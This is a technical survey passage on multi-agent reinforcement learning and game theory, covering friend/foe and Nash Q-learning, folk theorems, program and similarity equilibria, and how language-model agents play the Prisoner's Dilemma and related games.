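The learning rate η sets the size of the adjustment, and γ, which is below 1, makes later rewards count for less. With only one agent, the value of a state is the highest Q in it. With several, the value depends on what the others will do, and *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning: a critical survey* (Shoham, Powers and Grenager, 2003) traces the rules researchers have used to compute it. Michael Littman's minimax-Q (1994) uses the worst case. His *Friend-or-Foe Q-Learning in General-Sum Games* (2001) added a best-case version for players told that the other is a friend, and kept the minimax rule for foes. Hu and Wellman's Nash-Q uses a Nash equilibrium, and Greenwald and Hall's correlated-Q uses a correlated equilibrium.

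| Method | Value of the new state to player 1 |
|---|---|
| Friend-Q | max over a₁, a₂ of Q₁(s′, a₁, a₂) |
| Minimax-Q, or foe-Q | max over mixed p₁ of min over a₂ of Σ p₁(a₁)Q₁(s′, a₁, a₂) |
| Nash-Q | Player 1's payoff in a Nash equilibrium of the game with payoffs Q₁, Q₂ |
| Correlated-Q | Player 1's payoff in a correlated equilibrium of that game |

Suppose a delivery robot drives up to a junction where it and another robot face the payoffs from the traffic-light example. Each gets 6 if both yield and 0 if both go. If only one goes, it gets 7 and the other gets 2. The robot's old estimate for driving there was 4, it has just received a reward of 1, η is 0.5 and γ is 0.9. The new estimate is 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × (1 + 0.9V), or 2.5 + 0.45V.

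| Method | V | New estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Friend-Q | 7 | 5.65 |
| Foe-Q | 2 | 3.4 |
| Nash-Q | 2, 4.67 or 7 | 3.4, 4.6 or 5.65 |
| Correlated-Q, choosing the highest total | 5.25 | 4.86 |

If a detour is worth 4, the friend-Q robot prefers the junction and the foe-Q robot prefers the detour. Nash-Q gives either answer, depending on which equilibrium it uses. It also has to track the other robot's Q-values, which requires seeing that robot's rewards.

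Friend-Q and foe-Q estimates converge in every game if the players keep trying all joint actions and gradually lower the learning rate. Changing every number in a table by at most δ changes its maximum and its worst-case value by at most δ, so errors shrink as the discounted values pass from state to state. A Nash payoff, by contrast, can jump from 7 to 2 when the selected equilibrium changes. The convergence proof for Nash-Q therefore requires every game that arises during learning to have either an outcome that is best for everyone or an equilibrium in which no player is hurt when the others deviate. Shoham and colleagues consider it extremely unlikely that a game outside the common-payoff and zero-sum cases meets this condition. Correlated-Q converged in experiments but had no convergence proof. Zinkevich, Greenwald and Littman later found that in some stochastic games the Q-values don't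 contain enough information to work out the equilibrium strategies.

A learning algorithm can converge and still do badly. In matching pennies, a friend-Q player settles on one side of the coin and expects to win 1, but an opponent who notices will beat it every time. Mistaking a friend for a foe also leads to poor results. Two foe-Q drivers on a road without traffic rules each choose a side at random and end up on different sides half the time, although they could have agreed every time.

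At the junction, the result of a wrong assumption depends on what the other robot assumes. A friend-Q robot goes, expecting the other to yield, and a foe-Q robot yields. Two friend-Q robots crash and get 0 each, while two foe-Q robots get 6 each, three times what they expected. No equilibrium gives both robots an average that high. If the robots differ, the friend-Q robot gets 7 and the foe-Q robot gets 2. These payoffs match the original table, so choosing between the two assumptions is the same game as choosing whether to go or yield.

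### Sliding from hostile to friendly

Labelling every other agent a friend or a foe is crude. Ortega and Legg (2018), in *Modeling Friends and Foes*, replace the label with a number, β, that describes how the agent's surroundings react to its strategy. The environment has a baseline strategy Q(z), and departing from it has a cost. Its best response is

P(z) ∝ Q(z) × exp(β × U(z))

where U(z) is the agent's expected payoff if the environment does z. If β is positive, the environment shifts towards whatever helps the agent, and if β is negative, towards whatever hurts it. At zero it ignores the agent. Very large positive and negative values approach the best and worst cases. The agent responds in the same way, with its own parameter for how sharply it reacts, and Ortega and Legg prove that an equilibrium between the two always exists.

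In one example, a machine hides a reward behind one of two arms, with baseline probabilities of 0.4 and 0.6. An agent that picks an arm by tossing a fair coin wins half the time whatever β is. If the agent instead uses both arms equally often but predictably, the formula gives a success rate of 72 per cent at β = 1, 50 per cent at 0, 28 per cent at −1 and 13 per cent at −2. Predictable play raises the success rate when the machine is friendly (β > 0) and lowers it when the machine is hostile (β < 0), so comparing the two ways of playing can reveal which kind the agent is facing.

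In another experiment, the arms with higher average payoffs had less variable payoffs. The agent chose the arm with the highest average when β was near zero and mixed between arms when the machine was hostile. When the machine was friendly, the agent chose a single arm, switching to more variable arms as β rose, because a friendly machine can improve an uncertain payoff more easily than a nearly fixed one.

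The middle of this scale represents indifference, not mixed motives. The environment has no payoffs of its own, so β measures how strongly it reacts to the agent's interests. An opponent in the Prisoner's Dilemma defects whatever the agent does, which would fit β = 0 with a baseline of defection. But the model would not represent the fact that both players prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection.

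### Whether equilibrium is the right goal

Shoham and colleagues argue that the trouble with Nash-Q comes from an unclear goal. A player can act on a maximin strategy directly, but an equilibrium at most marks the point where players can stop learning. If there are several equilibria, the players need outside help to agree on one. Shoham and colleagues also question why the equilibrium of a single stage should matter to agents playing a longer game.

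"Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning: A Critical Survey" suggests separating four questions. The first is how people learn. The second is how a designer can give several agents learning rules that should lead to a good joint result. Equilibrium has no role there, since the agents aren't free to depart from their rules. The third is which learning rules are in equilibrium with each other when the choice of a rule is treated as a strategy in the longer game. The fourth, the one recommended for AI, is how best to learn against a given class of other agents. In the Trading Agent Competition, for example, teams built programs that forecast prices as if they were external events, without computing any equilibria.

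A later version of the argument drew replies in *Artificial Intelligence* in 2007. Tuomas Sandholm largely accepted the division but thought that future work should treat learning itself as strategic, which favours the third question. Peter Stone objected that game theory was too narrow, because many problems of learning among agents don't fit usefully into it. The preferred question is also incomplete until someone specifies the class of other agents, and if those agents are learning too, the class changes as they adapt.

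### Why learning can miss a Nash equilibrium

Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell (2003) studied "uncoupled" learning, in which no player's adjustments depend on the other players' payoffs. Best-response dynamics are uncoupled, as are most simple learning rules. Hart and Mas-Colell proved that if players adjust smoothly, without randomness, and react only to current strategies, no uncoupled rule reaches a Nash equilibrium in every game, even among games with a single equilibrium. A possible reason is that in a mixed equilibrium, each player's probabilities depend on the other players' payoffs, which an uncoupled player doesn't use.

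Players can get around this theorem by using memory and random experiments. They can keep trying new strategies until everyone is nearly satisfied, and some rules of this kind reach equilibrium. But Hart and Yishay Mansour proved in 2010 that the time uncoupled procedures need can grow exponentially with the number of players.

Even when players can use each other's payoffs, some games have no continuous process that leads steadily to equilibrium from every starting point. Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2023) found such a game, with three actions per player and equilibria that form a closed loop. The process would have to shrink the whole space of strategies, which has no hole, onto a ring, which is impossible to do continuously. The proof depends on exact ties between payoffs, which tiny changes would break. Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2026), in *Nash-convergence of Game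 Dynamics and Complexity*, show that without such ties, processes that always converge exist but are probably too hard to compute. They conjecture that if players could compute each step of such a process efficiently, every problem in PPAD could be solved quickly, and they prove this for three families of processes.

Simple learning rules can reliably reach a coarse correlated equilibrium, which is a weaker condition than Nash equilibrium. It is a distribution over outcomes from which no player would gain by committing to one action before the outcome is drawn. A player's regret is how much more it would have earned by using the best single action in every past round. Many simple rules bring average regret towards zero whatever the other players do. With K actions, average regret shrinks at a rate of about √((log K)/T) after T rounds, so halving it takes four times as many rounds. If all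 players use such rules, the overall frequencies of the outcomes approach a coarse correlated equilibrium.

The condition is quite loose. Suppose two people playing rock-paper-scissors always show the same sign, each a third of the time. Both average 0, and no fixed sign would do better, so this is a coarse correlated equilibrium. But a player told to show rock would know that the other was showing rock too, and would gain by switching to paper. Some learning rules also eliminate a player's regret about not replacing one action with another every time it was used, and these rules lead to ordinary correlated equilibria. In two-player zero-sum games, either kind of rule brings each player's average strategy to a Nash equilibrium. In all these results the averages converge, but play may keep cycling from round to round.

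### Equilibrium methods in 2026

Černý and colleagues' solver finds exact equilibria, up to numerical precision, in games with several players. Equilibrium strategies use only best responses, so each action's probability multiplied by its payoff shortfall from the best action is zero. The solver minimises the largest of these products. It divides the space of strategies into regions, calculates a lower bound for each, and discards any region whose bound is worse than the best solution so far. If it stops early, the largest product multiplied by the number of actions is an upper bound on what any player could gain by switching.

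Two earlier exact methods solved about a fifth of 96 test games within an hour, and the new one solved them all on a desktop computer. The games had five or six players with three to six actions each. Much larger games still can't be solved, mainly because the payoff table becomes too big to write down.

When no table is available, one can look for a common-payoff game that resembles the real one. *NePPO* (Kalanther, Bharvirkar and colleagues, 2026) trains agents to maximise a shared function, then trains a best response for each agent using its own reward. An agent's mismatch is the difference between its gain from switching to that best response and the resulting change in the shared function. If no agent's mismatch exceeds α, none can gain more than α by switching, so the method adjusts the shared function to reduce the largest mismatch. The shared function works like the potential of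 a potential game, except that it has to be accurate only near the solution.

In a simulation where some agents gather food while others chase them, the most any agent could gain by switching strategy was 17.3 under the new method, compared with 23.9 when each agent learned from its own reward and 51.8 when all learned from the sum of rewards. The new method therefore came closest to an equilibrium, but it was still some way off. The true figures may be higher, because another learning algorithm searched for the best responses and may have missed better ones.

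Even an exact equilibrium may be of little use with a partner who follows a different one. *Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (Gonzales, Horwitz and colleagues, 2026) instead uses an equilibrium in which players are imperfectly rational and risk-averse. Each player is more likely to choose better actions, and allows for others behaving worse than expected. In one version, each player faces something like Ortega and Legg's hostile environment, with the others' equilibrium strategies as its baseline. The more risk-averse the player is, the less it trusts that baseline and the more it plans for the worst case. If players are risk-averse and imperfectly rational enough, the equilibrium is unique, and small errors in estimated payoffs change it only slightly.

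In a stag hunt on a grid, the less cautious agents learned to hunt stag and earned about 60 per team, while the most cautious hunted hare and earned about 20. When partners began to act erratically, the cautious agents kept most of their earnings and the stag hunters lost much of theirs. But Gonzales and colleagues report these losses relative to each team's starting level, and a team that keeps all of 20 still earns less than one that keeps half of 60. The results were more favourable in Overcooked, a game in which two cooks must divide up the work in a small kitchen. The new agents earned more than agents trained with a Nash-based method when each played with its usual partner. When the two kinds were paired without having played together before, the new agents did at least as well as their partners every time.

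Another approach assumes the worst about the environment but not about the other agents. In *Sample-Efficient Distributionally Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Online Interaction*, Farhat, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) have each agent prepare for the most damaging change in how the environment behaves, within set limits, while the agents play an equilibrium among themselves. They prove that agents can learn such an equilibrium efficiently from experience in some settings. But if the worst case includes situations that never occur in training, then in some games every learning method falls short by a fixed amount per episode, however long it trains.

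## How repetition, commitment and similarity make cooperation an equilibrium

Two selfish players in the Prisoner's Dilemma have no equilibrium in which they cooperate. Cooperation can become an equilibrium if each player cares about the other. It can also become one if their objectives stay the same but the game changes so that they expect to meet again, can commit themselves in advance, or each have reason to think that the other will decide the same way.

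### Repetition and the folk theorem

Suppose the two players repeat the Prisoner's Dilemma indefinitely and see each other's past moves. Each round counts δ times as much as the one before, where δ is below 1, either because the players are impatient or because the game may end after any round. Each cooperates until someone defects, and from then on both defect forever. A player who expects this compares two sums:

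cooperating: 3 + 3δ + 3δ² + … = 3/(1 − δ)

defecting now: 5 + δ + δ² + … = 5 + δ/(1 − δ)

A defector gains 2 at once and loses 2 in every later round. Cooperating is therefore at least as good as defecting when 3 ≥ 5(1 − δ) + δ, or δ ≥ 1/2, which means that the next round counts at least half as much as the present one.

The folk theorem, so called because game theorists knew it in the 1950s before anyone had published it, generalises this to any repeated game. Suppose some pattern of play gives every player an average payoff above its minmax value. If the players are patient enough, the repeated game has a Nash equilibrium with those average payoffs. In this equilibrium, everyone follows the pattern until one player departs from it, and the others then hold that player to its minmax value forever. A patient player would lose more from this punishment than it would gain by departing. No equilibrium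 can give a player less than its minmax value, because the player could get at least that much by best-responding in each round.

The threat in this proof may not be credible, since punishing someone forever can hurt the punishers too. This problem doesn't arise in the Prisoner's Dilemma, because mutual defection is already an equilibrium of the single round. *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information* (Fudenberg and Maskin, 1986) proves that patient players can reach the same payoffs with credible threats. With two players, a departure from the agreed play leads each to limit the other's payoff as much as possible for a fixed number of rounds, and any further departure starts the punishment again. With more players, those who carry out a punishment may need a reward afterwards, and in some unusual games no such reward is possible.

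The theorem allows bad equilibria as well as good ones. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the column player might cooperate in every round while the row player defects in three rounds out of five. The row player then averages 4.2 per round and the column player 1.2. The column player accepts this because it would get only 1 per round if both defected forever.

Repetition can leave both players worse off than a single round would. The two drivers on a collision course average about 4.67 each in the mixed equilibrium. If they meet repeatedly, one possible equilibrium has them crash in half the rounds and take turns going in the rest, for an average of 2.25 each. A driver who refused to crash would from then on face an opponent who always goes, and could get at most 2 per round by yielding.

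Cooperation also depends on not knowing when the game will end. If both players know which round is last, they defect in it because defection can't be punished later. They then have nothing to lose by defecting in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Fudenberg and Maskin note that people often cooperate in long finite games anyway. One explanation is that each player thinks the other may, with small probability, be "irrational" and, for example, retaliate at its own expense. But Fudenberg and Maskin show that some kind of irrationality, however unlikely, can support any of the folk theorem's payoffs, so this explanation can fit almost any outcome.

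### Mistakes and the length of a punishment

Permanent retaliation is often harsher than it needs to be. Jacq, Perolat and colleagues (2020), in *Foolproof Cooperative Learning*, use a formula for the number of rounds that is enough when players don't discount the future:

rounds = (payoff from defecting − payoff from cooperating) / (payoff from cooperating − payoff when punished), rounded up

In the running game this is (5 − 3)/(3 − 1) = 1. If players discount future payoffs, one round of mutual defection is not enough. Two rounds are enough if δ is at least 0.62, and three if δ is at least 0.54.

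Keeping punishment short matters most when players sometimes misread each other's moves. Suppose δ is 0.99, and in 1 per cent of rounds both players wrongly conclude that someone has defected. With permanent retaliation, the first false alarm ends cooperation for good, and each player's discounted average payoff falls from 3 to about 2.0. If retaliation lasts only two rounds, the average is 2.96, and players still gain nothing by defecting. The players do worse if only one of them sees the false alarm, because the other then sees the retaliation as an unprovoked defection.

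Agents that are still learning have to try out actions to discover what they do, and other agents can mistake these experiments for defection. Jacq and colleagues built agents that learn a cooperative strategy and a punishment together, and proved that in symmetric repeated games no agent gains in the long run by using a different learning method. The agents tell each other when they are experimenting. Without those messages, they would have to guess whether a strange move was an experiment or a defection. The guarantee covers only one defector at a time, not a group that defects together.

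### Contracts and mediators

A binding contract can make cooperation an equilibrium even in a game played only once. Suppose payoffs are in money, and the players agree that anyone who defects must pay the other 3. A lone defector then gets 5 − 3 = 2, and the cooperator gets 0 + 3 = 3. If both defect, the payments cancel and each gets 1. Cooperating now pays 3 whatever the other player does, while defecting pays at most 2. Any agreed payment above 2 makes cooperating the better choice. The contract requires an outside party who can see what the players did and enforce the payment.

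A mediator needs less power. It moves no money and punishes nobody, but plays on behalf of anyone who asks. Suppose it announces that it will cooperate for both players if both delegate to it, and will defect for a player who delegates alone:

| | Delegate | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Delegate** | **3**, **3** | **5**, 0 | **1**, 1 |
| **Cooperate** | 0, **5** | 3, 3 | 0, **5** |
| **Defect** | 1, **1** | **5**, 0 | **1**, **1** |

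It is an equilibrium for both players to delegate to the mediator. Mutual defection is still an equilibrium too, but a player never does worse by delegating than by defecting. The mediator works because a player who delegates can no longer defect if the other player also delegates. A traffic light, by contrast, only gives advice, and selfish players in the Prisoner's Dilemma would ignore advice to cooperate.

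### Programs that read each other

Players can also commit without a third party if each can inspect the other's commitment. In the setting that Moshe Tennenholtz called program equilibrium in 2004, each player submits a computer program, which receives the other program's source code and then chooses an action. A pair of programs is an equilibrium if neither player could gain by submitting a different one. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, point out that company bylaws or constitutions could also serve as the programs, so long as each side can read the other's.

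The simplest cooperative program cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own and defects otherwise. If both players submit it, each gets 3. If one player submits anything else, the other's program defects, so the player who switched gets at most 1. Mutual cooperation is therefore an equilibrium of a game played only once. Two programs that always defect are also in equilibrium.

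Tennenholtz proved a folk theorem for this setting. According to *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024), the theorem is that a program equilibrium can achieve any payoffs the players could get with independent strategies, provided each player gets at least its minmax value. The players don't need to be patient, because punishment comes in the same round as the deviation.

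These equilibria are fragile because they depend on identical text. If two programmers have the same idea but one adds a comment, their programs will defect against each other. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) gives the example of a version in C++ and a version in Python, which will also defect against each other.

A sturdier program looks at what the other program does. One kind searches for a proof, up to some maximum length, that the other will cooperate with it, and defects if it finds none. Nobody can exploit it, since it cooperates only when it has proved that the other will too. Two such programs cooperate with each other if the maximum length is large enough, even though each one's choice depends on the other's. This follows from Löb's theorem, a result in logic. Under the theorem, a system that can prove "if this statement is provable,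 then it is true" can also prove the statement itself. Here the statement is "both programs cooperate". If it were provable, both programs would find the proof and cooperate, which would make it true. The system can prove this, so by Löb's theorem it can prove that both cooperate. The 2016 paper adapts the theorem to searches of limited length.

Cooper and colleagues doubt that this would work when the other program is a large neural network, because it may be impossible to prove anything about its behaviour. They prefer programs that simulate each other. In the simplest version, a program cooperates outright with a small probability ε, and otherwise simulates the other program and copies its action. When two of these programs meet, each simulation starts another until one program cooperates outright, and then every program in the chain cooperates. In the running game, always cooperating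 is a best response to this program if ε is at most 1/3.

With three players, the chain of simulations becomes a tree. Each program simulates two others, so if ε is below 1/2, each simulation starts more than one new simulation on average, and the process may never stop. Cooper and colleagues solve this by giving all the programs a shared list of random numbers, which they use to set how deep the simulation goes. The programs can then reach any payoffs above the minmax values. Cooper and colleagues also prove that without shared randomness, programs that rely on simulation cannot reach all the payoffs in Tennenholtz's theorem.

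All of these programs read the other's code in full. Duclaux and colleagues also studied programs with only partial information about each other. In their Prisoner's Dilemma experiments, more information allowed more cooperation in equilibrium and led to more cooperation in a model of evolution where successful programs become more common.

### Similar players

Two copies of the same AI system might cooperate without reading each other's code, if each reasons that the other will reach the same decision. Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, extend this idea to players who are only partly alike. In a Nash equilibrium, a player who considers switching strategy assumes that the other will not switch. In a similarity equilibrium, the player assumes that the other will make the same switch with probability b. For a symmetric two-player game in which both use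 strategy s, the condition is

u(s, s) ≥ u(s′, b s′ + (1 − b) s) for every alternative strategy s′

The second strategy on the right is a mixture in which the other player uses s′ with probability b and s otherwise. At b = 0 this is the condition for a Nash equilibrium. At b = 1 the players act as exact copies and must use whichever strategy is best when both use it.

In the running game, suppose both players cooperate and one considers defecting for certain. The other would defect too with probability b, so the defector's expected payoff is b × 1 + (1 − b) × 5 = 5 − 4b. This is no better than the 3 from mutual cooperation if b is at least 1/2.

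The definition also covers mixed strategies, which are more tempting. If the player defects with probability d, it expects the other to defect with probability bd, and its expected gain is

d(2 − 3b − bd)

When d is small, this is positive for any b below 2/3, so cooperation is a similarity equilibrium only if b is at least 2/3. Occasional defection is harder to deter because the two players' defections rarely coincide. A player gains 2 when it defects alone and loses 3 when the other player defects alone, so deterring it requires the other player to defect at least two thirds as often as it does. The same calculation applies to the program that copies its opponent with probability 1 − ε and otherwise cooperates, which is why its ε can't exceed 1/3.

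Mutual defection is an equilibrium only up to b = 1/4. In between, each player cooperates with probability (4b − 1)/(1 + b):

| Similarity b | Probability of cooperating | Payoff to each |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1/4 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.4 | 0.43 | 2.10 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 2.56 |
| 2/3 to 1 | 1 | 3 |

Similarity can remove bad equilibria that concern for others leaves in place. In the Traveler's Dilemma with claims from 2 to 100, both travellers claiming 2 remains an equilibrium until λ, the weight on the other player, passes 1/2. Both claiming 2 stops being a similarity equilibrium once b exceeds 0.02, because even a small chance that the other traveller will also switch to 100 makes switching worthwhile. Both claiming 100 becomes a similarity equilibrium at b = 1/2. When b is between 0.02 and 1/2, the game has no similarity equilibrium, although every finite game has a Nash equilibrium.

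In the public goods game with doubled contributions, a hundred selfish people would each have to give away 98 per cent of their earnings before contributing was worthwhile. If they relied on similarity instead, they would need a level of only 0.49, because each person's decision is evidence about what the other 99 will do.

Decision theorists disagree about whether anyone should reason this way. Under evidential decision theory, an agent treats its own choice as evidence about what similar agents will choose. Under causal decision theory, it considers only what its choice causes. Its defection doesn't cause the other player to defect, so a causal reasoner defects even against a near-perfect copy of itself. Kundu and colleagues leave this question open and ask whether their definition describes how language models behave.

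### Testing similarity on language models

Kundu and colleagues had nine models play a Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0. They told each model to maximise its own points and gave it a percentage for how similar the other agent's decision-making was to its own. With these payoffs, the similarity threshold for cooperation is 1/2, whether or not mixed strategies are considered.

When the prompt didn't mention similarity, every model except the old GPT-4o defected almost every time. Six of the nine always defected at 0 per cent similarity, reached full cooperation somewhere between 60 and 80 per cent, and always cooperated at 100 per cent. GPT-5.4 mini defected throughout, reasoning that defection was dominant even against an identical agent. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most at 80 per cent similarity, where it did so 70 per cent of the time, and never cooperated at 100 per cent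 similarity.

Several results fit the theory well. When the researchers raised the benefits of cooperation so that the predicted threshold fell to 20 or 10 per cent, three of the five models they retested almost always cooperated from somewhere between 10 and 30 per cent upwards. Gemini 3 Flash, set to reason at length, switched sharply at 50 per cent. The models' written reasoning was mostly about their own payoffs and seldom about the total, so they don't seem to have cooperated out of generosity.

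Other results fit less well. A public goods game with three players had the same predicted threshold of 1/2, but the models cooperated much less in it. Some also cooperated less when the prompt described the agents as, say, 20 per cent different instead of 80 per cent similar. The most worrying result came from similarity scores described as coming from coin tosses or dice, which carried no information. Only two of the five models recognised these scores as noise, and even those sometimes cooperated when the score was 100 per cent. A false claim of similarity could therefore lead some models to cooperate with an agent that will defect.

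Similarity scores based on real behaviour gave mixed results. When the score was how often two models gave the same answers to moral questions, the models averaged 1.73 points, close to the 2 they would get from full cooperation. When the score came from a very hard exam on which the models' answers differed, they averaged 1.02, barely above the payoff for mutual defection.

### Agreeing on what to enforce

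Repetition and commitment usually create many equilibria, so the players still have to choose one. In *Towards cooperation in learning games*, Clifton and Riché suggest that the people who deploy AI agents agree beforehand on a welfare function, a formula that scores outcomes for the group. Each agent learns the strategy that maximises this score. It also learns a strategy that minimises the other agent's reward, which it uses as punishment when the other seems to be pursuing something else. Ideally, nobody could then gain by deploying a different learning algorithm.

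The agents see each other's actions but not the strategies behind them, so each tests statistically whether the other is behaving like a cooperative learner. The designer has to decide how strict the test should be. Clifton and Riché tried three settings in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma where each player gets −1 per round for mutual cooperation and −2 for mutual defection. Over 4,000 rounds, two agents using the strictest test averaged −1.28 and −1.20, while two using the most lenient averaged −1.11 each. But when the most lenient agent faced an exploiter built to defect whenever it expected a lenient test to miss it, the lenient agent averaged −1.41 and the exploiter −0.98. Against the same exploiter, the strictest agent averaged −0.91 and the exploiter −1.81. In longer runs, every pairing settled into cooperation.

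All this assumes that the two sides have agreed on a welfare function. Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021), in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, show what can go wrong if they haven't. Two players want to attend the same concert, and get nothing if they go to different ones. Bach pays them 4 and 1, and Stravinsky pays 2 each. Three common welfare functions recommend three different plans:

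| Plan | Payoffs | Sum (utilitarian) | Lower payoff (egalitarian) | Product (Nash) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bach | 4, 1 | **5** | 1 | 4 |
| Stravinsky | 2, 2 | 4 | **2** | 4 |
| Toss one coin for both | 3, 1.5 | 4.5 | 1.5 | **4.5** |

The units of the payoffs matter here too. If we multiply the second player's payoffs by four, maximising the sum selects Stravinsky, while maximising the lower payoff selects Bach. Only maximising the product still selects the same plan as before.

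When one agent maximised the sum and the other cared about equality, they kept going to different concerts. Neither punished the other, because missing each other brings no gain and so didn't look like cheating. But a fair-minded action can look like cheating in a slightly richer game. Suppose the row player can work on a joint project or shut it down for the round, and the column player can join the project or take a side job:

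| | Join | Side job |
|---|---|---|
| **Work** | 4, 1 | 0, 3 |
| **Shut down** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

The row player wants the highest total, so it expects the column player to join every round, which would give the row player 4 and the column player 1. To deter selfish side jobs, it shuts the project down for three rounds after each side job, the shortest punishment that makes joining strictly better for a patient, selfish column player. The column player wants equal shares, so it takes the side job in every second round that the project is running, which would give each player an average of 2. The result is a repeating cycle of one joint round, one side job and three rounds of shutdown. Each player averages 0.8, less than under either plan, although both are following an impartial principle.

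Stastny and colleagues saw the same kind of mistake in a game where two agents collect coins on a grid. One agent took some coins for itself to even out the rewards, and the other classified this as defection and punished it. To prevent this, they give each agent a list of acceptable welfare functions. Before punishing, the agent checks whether the other's behaviour fits any function on its list, and if so it picks again from the list. In the concert game, coordination then failed only when the two lists shared no function.

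However, an agent that accepts both principles ends up following whichever one an inflexible partner insists on. In the concert game, insisting on the utilitarian principle gets the first player 4 instead of 2, insisting on the egalitarian principle gets the second player 2 instead of 1, and if both insist, neither gets anything. The people who write the lists of accepted principles are therefore in much the same position as the two drivers on a collision course, each hoping the other will yield.

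## What language-model agents do in mixed-motive games

An experiment that compares a language model's play with a Nash equilibrium jointly tests the assumptions that the model best-responds, correctly predicts the other players' behaviour, and is trying to maximise the points described in the prompt. If its play differs from the equilibrium, any of these assumptions may be wrong.

### One-shot games with a stated goal

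Nash equilibrium predicts models' choices best when they play once and the prompt tells each to maximise its own points. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested six models in the Prisoner's Dilemma, a three-player public goods game, a Traveler's Dilemma with claims from 2 to 5, and a trust game. In the trust game, an investor decides whether to entrust more money to a partner, who decides at the same time whether to share the returns. Each game has a single equilibrium, in which every player gets less than if all cooperated.

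Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, Qwen3-30B and Gemini 3 Flash nearly always chose the equilibrium action. Gemini did so both with and without step-by-step reasoning. The exception was the older GPT-4o, which cooperated about a fifth of the time in the public goods game and about half the time in the other games.

Two studies from 2025, by Li and Shirado and by Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues, found that models trained to reason at length free-ride in public goods games. In CoopEval, models without such reasoning free-rode too, so reasoning can't be the whole explanation. Tewolde and colleagues suspect that these models free-ride because developers now train all their models on text written by reasoning models.

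Defection is dominant in the Prisoner's Dilemma and the public goods game, so a model can reach the equilibrium without predicting what the other players will do. The stag hunt is harder because it has two pure equilibria. Without any help, the six models averaged 3.67 points out of a possible 5, and GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 often failed to reach the better equilibrium.

Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, observed equilibrium play in a game with a continuous range of choices. Agents bid for shares of a resource, and each pays its bid and receives a share proportional to it. If two agents each value the whole resource at 2, both bid 0.5 in equilibrium, for a net payoff of 0.5 each. If both bid 0.1 instead, they get the same shares and a net payoff of 0.9 each. When prompted to maximise their payoff in the current round and ignore later rounds, agents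 running on Google's Gemini Pro best-responded and settled at the equilibrium.

### Competitive games and steps of reasoning

*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) is the widest comparison, covering 25 models from seven developers in 38 games and nearly 52,000 trials. The models behaved alike in competitive and coordination games. For example, their coordination rates were all between 62 and 85 per cent. Affonso also reports that they came close to the equilibrium in matching pennies and bid truthfully in auctions where truthful bidding is the dominant strategy.

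However, the scores mainly show that the models resemble each other, which they could do without best-responding. Matching pennies is also a weak test, because a player who picks sides at random without any thought already plays the equilibrium strategy.

The beauty contest tests reasoning about others more directly. Each player names a number from 0 to 100, and whoever is closest to two thirds of the average wins. A player who expects the others to average 50 should say 33. A player who expects everyone else to reason that way should say 22, and the same reasoning leads to 15, 10 and eventually 0, the only equilibrium. Economists call someone who takes k of these steps a level-k player. People average about 37 on their first try, so a model playing against a large group of people should answer about 24 and will lose if it answers 0.

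Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, tested six sizes of Qwen 2.5, an older model family, from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. The tests covered 360 combinations of size, wording, training and technical settings. Up to 14 billion parameters, larger models mostly gave lower numbers, as if they took more steps of reasoning. The largest model instead answered 44.4 every time. That is 100 multiplied twice by two thirds, so it may have started from the highest possible number and stopped after two steps. Each model's answers clustered on one or two numbers, whereas people's answers spread over several levels.

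Teo also ran a ten-round public goods game. People usually start by contributing about half their tokens and then cut back by nearly one token per round, whereas the models' contributions stayed level or rose. The largest model contributed two or three tokens more when the game might continue indefinitely than when it had a known end. But it almost always kept contributing in the final round, even when the prompt said it was the last. Teo concludes that the models recall a level of play that suits the type of game and stick to it, without updating their expectations or reasoning backwards from the end.

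### Repeated games and the last round

Some of the newer models in Affonso's study reacted to the previous round. Cooperation rates in repeated social dilemmas ranged from 1.5 per cent for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6. The company that developed a model was a better predictor of its rate than the model's size or reasoning ability. Between generations, the rate for OpenAI's models fell from 50 per cent for GPT-4o Mini to 6 per cent for GPT-5 Mini, while the rate for Google's rose from 8 per cent for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 57 per cent for Gemini 3 Flash.

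The two extremes are not strictly comparable because the models faced different opponents. Sixteen mostly small models played each other as well as fixed strategies, while nine larger ones, including Claude Opus 4.6, played only fixed strategies, with one trial per condition. Anthropic's larger models cooperated about 30 percentage points more than its smaller ones, but some of that gap may come from the difference in opponents, since a model that copies its opponent will cooperate more against more cooperative ones. The OpenAI and Google trends don't have this problem because all four of those models are among the 16.

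The prompts specified ten rounds. If both players are selfish and this is common knowledge, they reason backwards from the last round and defect in every round. But always defecting may be a mistake against a fixed strategy, such as one that starts by cooperating and then copies the model's previous move. Against that strategy, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, a model earns 14 points by always defecting, 30 by always cooperating, and 32 by cooperating for nine rounds and defecting in the tenth. Gemini 3 Pro's play resembled this last plan. It cooperated more than half the time in each of the first nine rounds and never in the tenth. Its early cooperation departs from the equilibrium but may well have been a best response.

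Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated almost every time in the first round and 57 per cent of the time in the last, when people typically cooperate 10 to 20 per cent of the time. Affonso suggests that Anthropic's training made cooperation an end in itself, but can't rule out that the model tended not to reason backwards from the last round.

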